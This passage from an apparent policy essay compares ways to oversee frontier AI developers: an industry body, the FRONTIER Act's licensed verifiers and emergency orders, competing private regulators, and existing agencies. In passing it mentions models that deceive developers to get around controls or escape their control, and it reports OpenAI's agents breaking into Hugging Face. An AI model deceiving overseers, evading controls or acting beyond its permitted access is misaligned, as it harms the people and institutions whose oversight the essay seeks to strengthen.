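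The SEC would be an odd choice to oversee a self-regulatory organisation for frontier AI. It knows how to supervise such organisations, but it has no particular knowledge of biology or cyberattacks. If it could not question the organisation's tests, it would depend on the organisation as heavily as the FAA depended on Boeing.

Industry funding is another difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI evaluator to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 crisis, took fees from the companies they rated. FINRA tries to prevent such conflicts of interest by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry, but those representatives may develop conflicts of their own. FINRA also has thousands of member firms, whereas an AI body would have about five and could lose a large share of its budget if any one of them left.

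One proposal would divide the work and the funding among several groups. Neutral funders would pay for writing the specifications, developers would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use, and institutions with a public mission would do the evaluations. Each developer would have to commit to several years of both funding and access, including access to unreleased models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

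This is an improvement, though if every evaluator relied on the shared tools, one flaw in them could undermine all the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues also want the body to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a test result goes out of date when the model changes. That is sensible, but Olken's auditors showed the limits of checking procedures, so the body would also need to keep attacking the models.

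The body would also hold secrets that FINRA never has. Its testers might find a new way to build a weapon, and its access to every developer's unreleased models would make it a target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing ratings, sharing detailed findings with the developer in confidence, and classifying only the most dangerous details. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. Congress should probably define in advance what belongs in each category, as they suggest, because an official free to classify anything could use that power to hide a bad decision.

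Antitrust law is a problem for any industry body without a public supervisor. Amodei said in September that developers would need a government waiver before they could coordinate limits on the pace of progress. Stock exchanges had a similar problem. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court let a broker sue after the exchange had its members cut off his private telephone lines without giving him a reason or a hearing. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court protected the exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to supervise them. A public supervisor therefore gives an industry body antitrust protection as well as credibility.

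Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on limits among themselves, and those limits would need protection of this kind. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which the laboratories are planning, might need it too if its standards restricted what members could build. Unless a law backed the authority, a developer could also reject its verdict on a model and release the model anyway.

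The most encouraging precedent for this design is the nuclear industry's institute, which had a strong regulator behind it. Hassabis's body would start closer to the chemical industry's code because participation would be voluntary. It would move towards the nuclear model only if Congress or an agency made its tests compulsory.

### Licensed verifiers under a government office

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July. In a statement that Trahan's office published, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he noted some flaws (Capitol Releases).

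The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its risks by the time of release. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an auditor each year. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organisation. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers and write minimum requirements for the frameworks.

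The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, and the verifier checks whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The White House accord lacks this second check, since its auditors need only check whether the company's controls work as intended. The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and its remit includes internal use. At least every six months, it reports to the government and the developer at the same time. On the 737 MAX, by contrast, Boeing's authorised employees reported problems to their own company but not to the FAA.

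The standard a model must meet is a weak point of the bill. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits, and its worst accident would do $500 billion of damage. On a simple reading, it would pass as long as the chance of that accident was below 10%. Few people would accept that risk from a power station. The Under Secretary could set stricter requirements, but otherwise a private verifier would decide how much danger the public should bear, and elected officials are better suited to make that decision.

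The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model, including its development and internal use, if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the process would work like this:

1. A verifier that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order, which expires after 45 days.
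3. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.
4. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to a federal court in Washington.

A developer that breaks an order could face a fine of $10 million a day. A developer at the bottom of the top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would exceed its revenue. A much larger developer might afford the fine, but wilful violations would also be crimes.

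This would have given the June action against Anthropic a stated reason, an expiry date and a route for appeal. The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a rival country. Courts would have to decide how far that exception goes.

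In the water-utility case, a test result alone would not trigger the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which applies to stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The developer's summary of internal risks is due only every three months, so it could arrive after the release. The government would probably have to learn of the finding from the verifier, who would have to consider the danger imminent. If the verifier thought the danger serious but not imminent, it could recommend repairs, but the July bill gives the government little power to require them before release.

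Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has long promoted independent verification, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close gaps early. Trahan's outline of 19 November would add corrective orders, create an Office of AI Security and let the government assign evaluators to developers. Assignment is probably the most valuable change, because the July bill lets each developer pick its own verifier. The Gujarat experiment suggests assignment would work better if a central fund paid the verifiers and other people repeated some of their tests.

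The July bill gives verifiers one good incentive. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. A verifier that keeps quiet to please a client could therefore lose its business. This works only if someone discovers the problem. If a lax verifier's clients had a 5% chance each year of an accident that exposed its mistakes, the verifier would have a 77% chance of keeping its licence for five years (0.95⁵). Planting faults in test models would expose the verifier much sooner.

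The Under Secretary can raise the 10^26 threshold but cannot lower it, so only Congress could respond if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. Anthropic's plan to move to capability thresholds would avoid this problem if someone could measure capabilities reliably.

Critics also worry about who would run the office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote, although the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. It says this is probably a drafting accident, but one cabinet member would still control both the emergency orders and the official who licenses the verifiers. *Congress moves at tech pace* credits the bill with making much more visible but criticizes it for letting the government act only on large events. The bill also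 has no section protecting whistleblowers, while Anthropic's weaker draft does.

The main disagreement was over state regulation. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's November outline would let states keep stronger laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Matt Schruers, whose trade group represents technology companies, argues for a single national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

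A federal minimum fits the evidence better than a federal maximum. Several states might notice a danger that one office had missed, and if federal officials became lenient, a state could still act. Developers would have to pay to comply with different rules, but five very large companies can afford lawyers. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws counted as "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). For example, it would be hard to classify a state law that required more audits but accepted weaker ones.

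The House has referred the July bill to two committees (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on 1 December. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. She had not released its full text by 29 November.

Another bipartisan group published an outline of a bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day as Trahan's (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Its sponsors have not yet published statutory language, so the exact powers an overseer would have under it are unknown.

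### Competing private regulators

In the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers judge developers against a public standard. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes the more radical idea of letting private bodies write the rules too. Government would decide what outcomes it wanted, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators that could show they achieved them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and government would check their results.

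Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers certified by a licensed private body would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government could revoke the private body's licence if it did its job badly.

Nobody yet knows how to test frontier models well. This is a problem for every other design, but competition could help. One agency might choose a poor method and keep it for years, whereas rival bodies would try several. Private bodies could also pay enough to hire people from the laboratories. Fathom similarly argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for a new law.

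But a developer may not want the regulator with the best method, and a private regulator with only one or two clients could hardly afford to lose one by being strict. Hadfield and Clark rely on government to prevent a race to the bottom by measuring results. Government could probably do this for everyday harms such as fraud, but catastrophes are too rare to measure that way.

The government could measure private regulators' skill in advance by sending them all the same models with planted faults. It could also assign developers to regulators, so that the regulators would compete for its approval instead of for clients. But the government would then need capable testers of its own, and the design would be much like Trahan's.

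Another weakness of Ball's voluntary scheme is that it can attract careless developers more than careful ones. A developer gains by joining if the certificate costs less than the lawsuits it avoids. Suppose certification costs $50 million, and a careful developer expects to pay $20 million a year in lawsuits over misuse, while a careless one expects to pay $200 million. The careless developer joins and the careful one stays out, which is the adverse selection that Lenox described in industry codes. This would do no harm if certification made the careless developer careful, but that depends on the private regulator being strict with a paying client.

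The scheme would also give up lawsuits over ordinary misuse, where liability works best. Ball could reply that negligence law is too uncertain to guide engineers, and that clear rules would change their behaviour more than the remote prospect of a jury trial. That point about courts is fair, but a legislature could meet it by letting developers use certification as evidence of care without giving them complete protection.

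### Existing agencies and general law

The last design needs no new overseer and leaves courts and agencies to deal with the harms they already understand. The June executive order comes close to this design. It rules out compulsory licences and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who commit crimes with AI, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026).

Its supporters often argue that new rules would protect the largest companies from competition. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Le Pogam criticized Amodei's November essay on similar grounds, saying that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut everyone else out.

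The charge has some basis. Many compliance costs are fixed, so evaluations costing $50 million would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer earning $50 billion and 10% from one earning $500 million. Companies that already do their own testing would also like the law to require the tests they use.

But most of the proposals exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty applies only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and a start-up that builds products on someone else's model would have no duties as a frontier developer. The rules could even help smaller rivals by slowing the leaders down. The charge is stronger in the case of firms just below the leaders, such as one that has spent $9 billion and would take on new duties if it grew. It is also a stronger objection to letting developers write the standards than to having standards, so it applies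 more to an industry-funded body than to a public agency.

Relying on existing law also leaves large gaps. Criminal law works best when a person intends the crime, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to break into Hugging Face. Sector agencies have no clear responsibility for a model still in training.

The Cato essay proposes to fix this by attaching private evaluators to existing agencies. One group would test for cyber risks under the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier and set a minimum standard for every evaluator. A federal agency would either make any decision to compel disclosure or stop a release itself, or promptly review the decision before it took effect.

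This is probably the best proposal for distributed oversight, because each supervisor would know something about the danger it oversees, and public bodies would keep the power to coerce. It could still miss a model that escapes its developer's control or speeds up AI research, since no existing agency is responsible for either danger. CAISI could take on those cases if Congress gave it the staff and the power to issue orders. The essay acknowledges that developers might also try to have their models classified under the easiest evaluator. Requiring every frontier model to go through every group would prevent that, but it would also create more chances to block a safe one.

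### What Congress might pass

By early December, Congress had not passed a law to create any of the designs that need one. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and perhaps a vote on a combined AI package in December. Part of that package was disputed because it would suspend state laws for three years if they regulate how companies build models. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah.

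In the new Senate, an AI bill would usually need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Wiblin thinks this is possible but expects that Congress would have trouble overriding a veto of a strong bill. He thinks narrower measures, such as incident reporting to Congress and whistleblower protection, have a better chance, as do provisions attached to bills that Congress has to pass.

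Those two measures would fit into any of the five designs. They would improve monitoring, which several incidents in 2026 showed to be poor, and a later regulator could use the reports. They would not give anyone a new power to stop a model, so officials who read an alarming report would still have to rely on export controls or a request to the developer.
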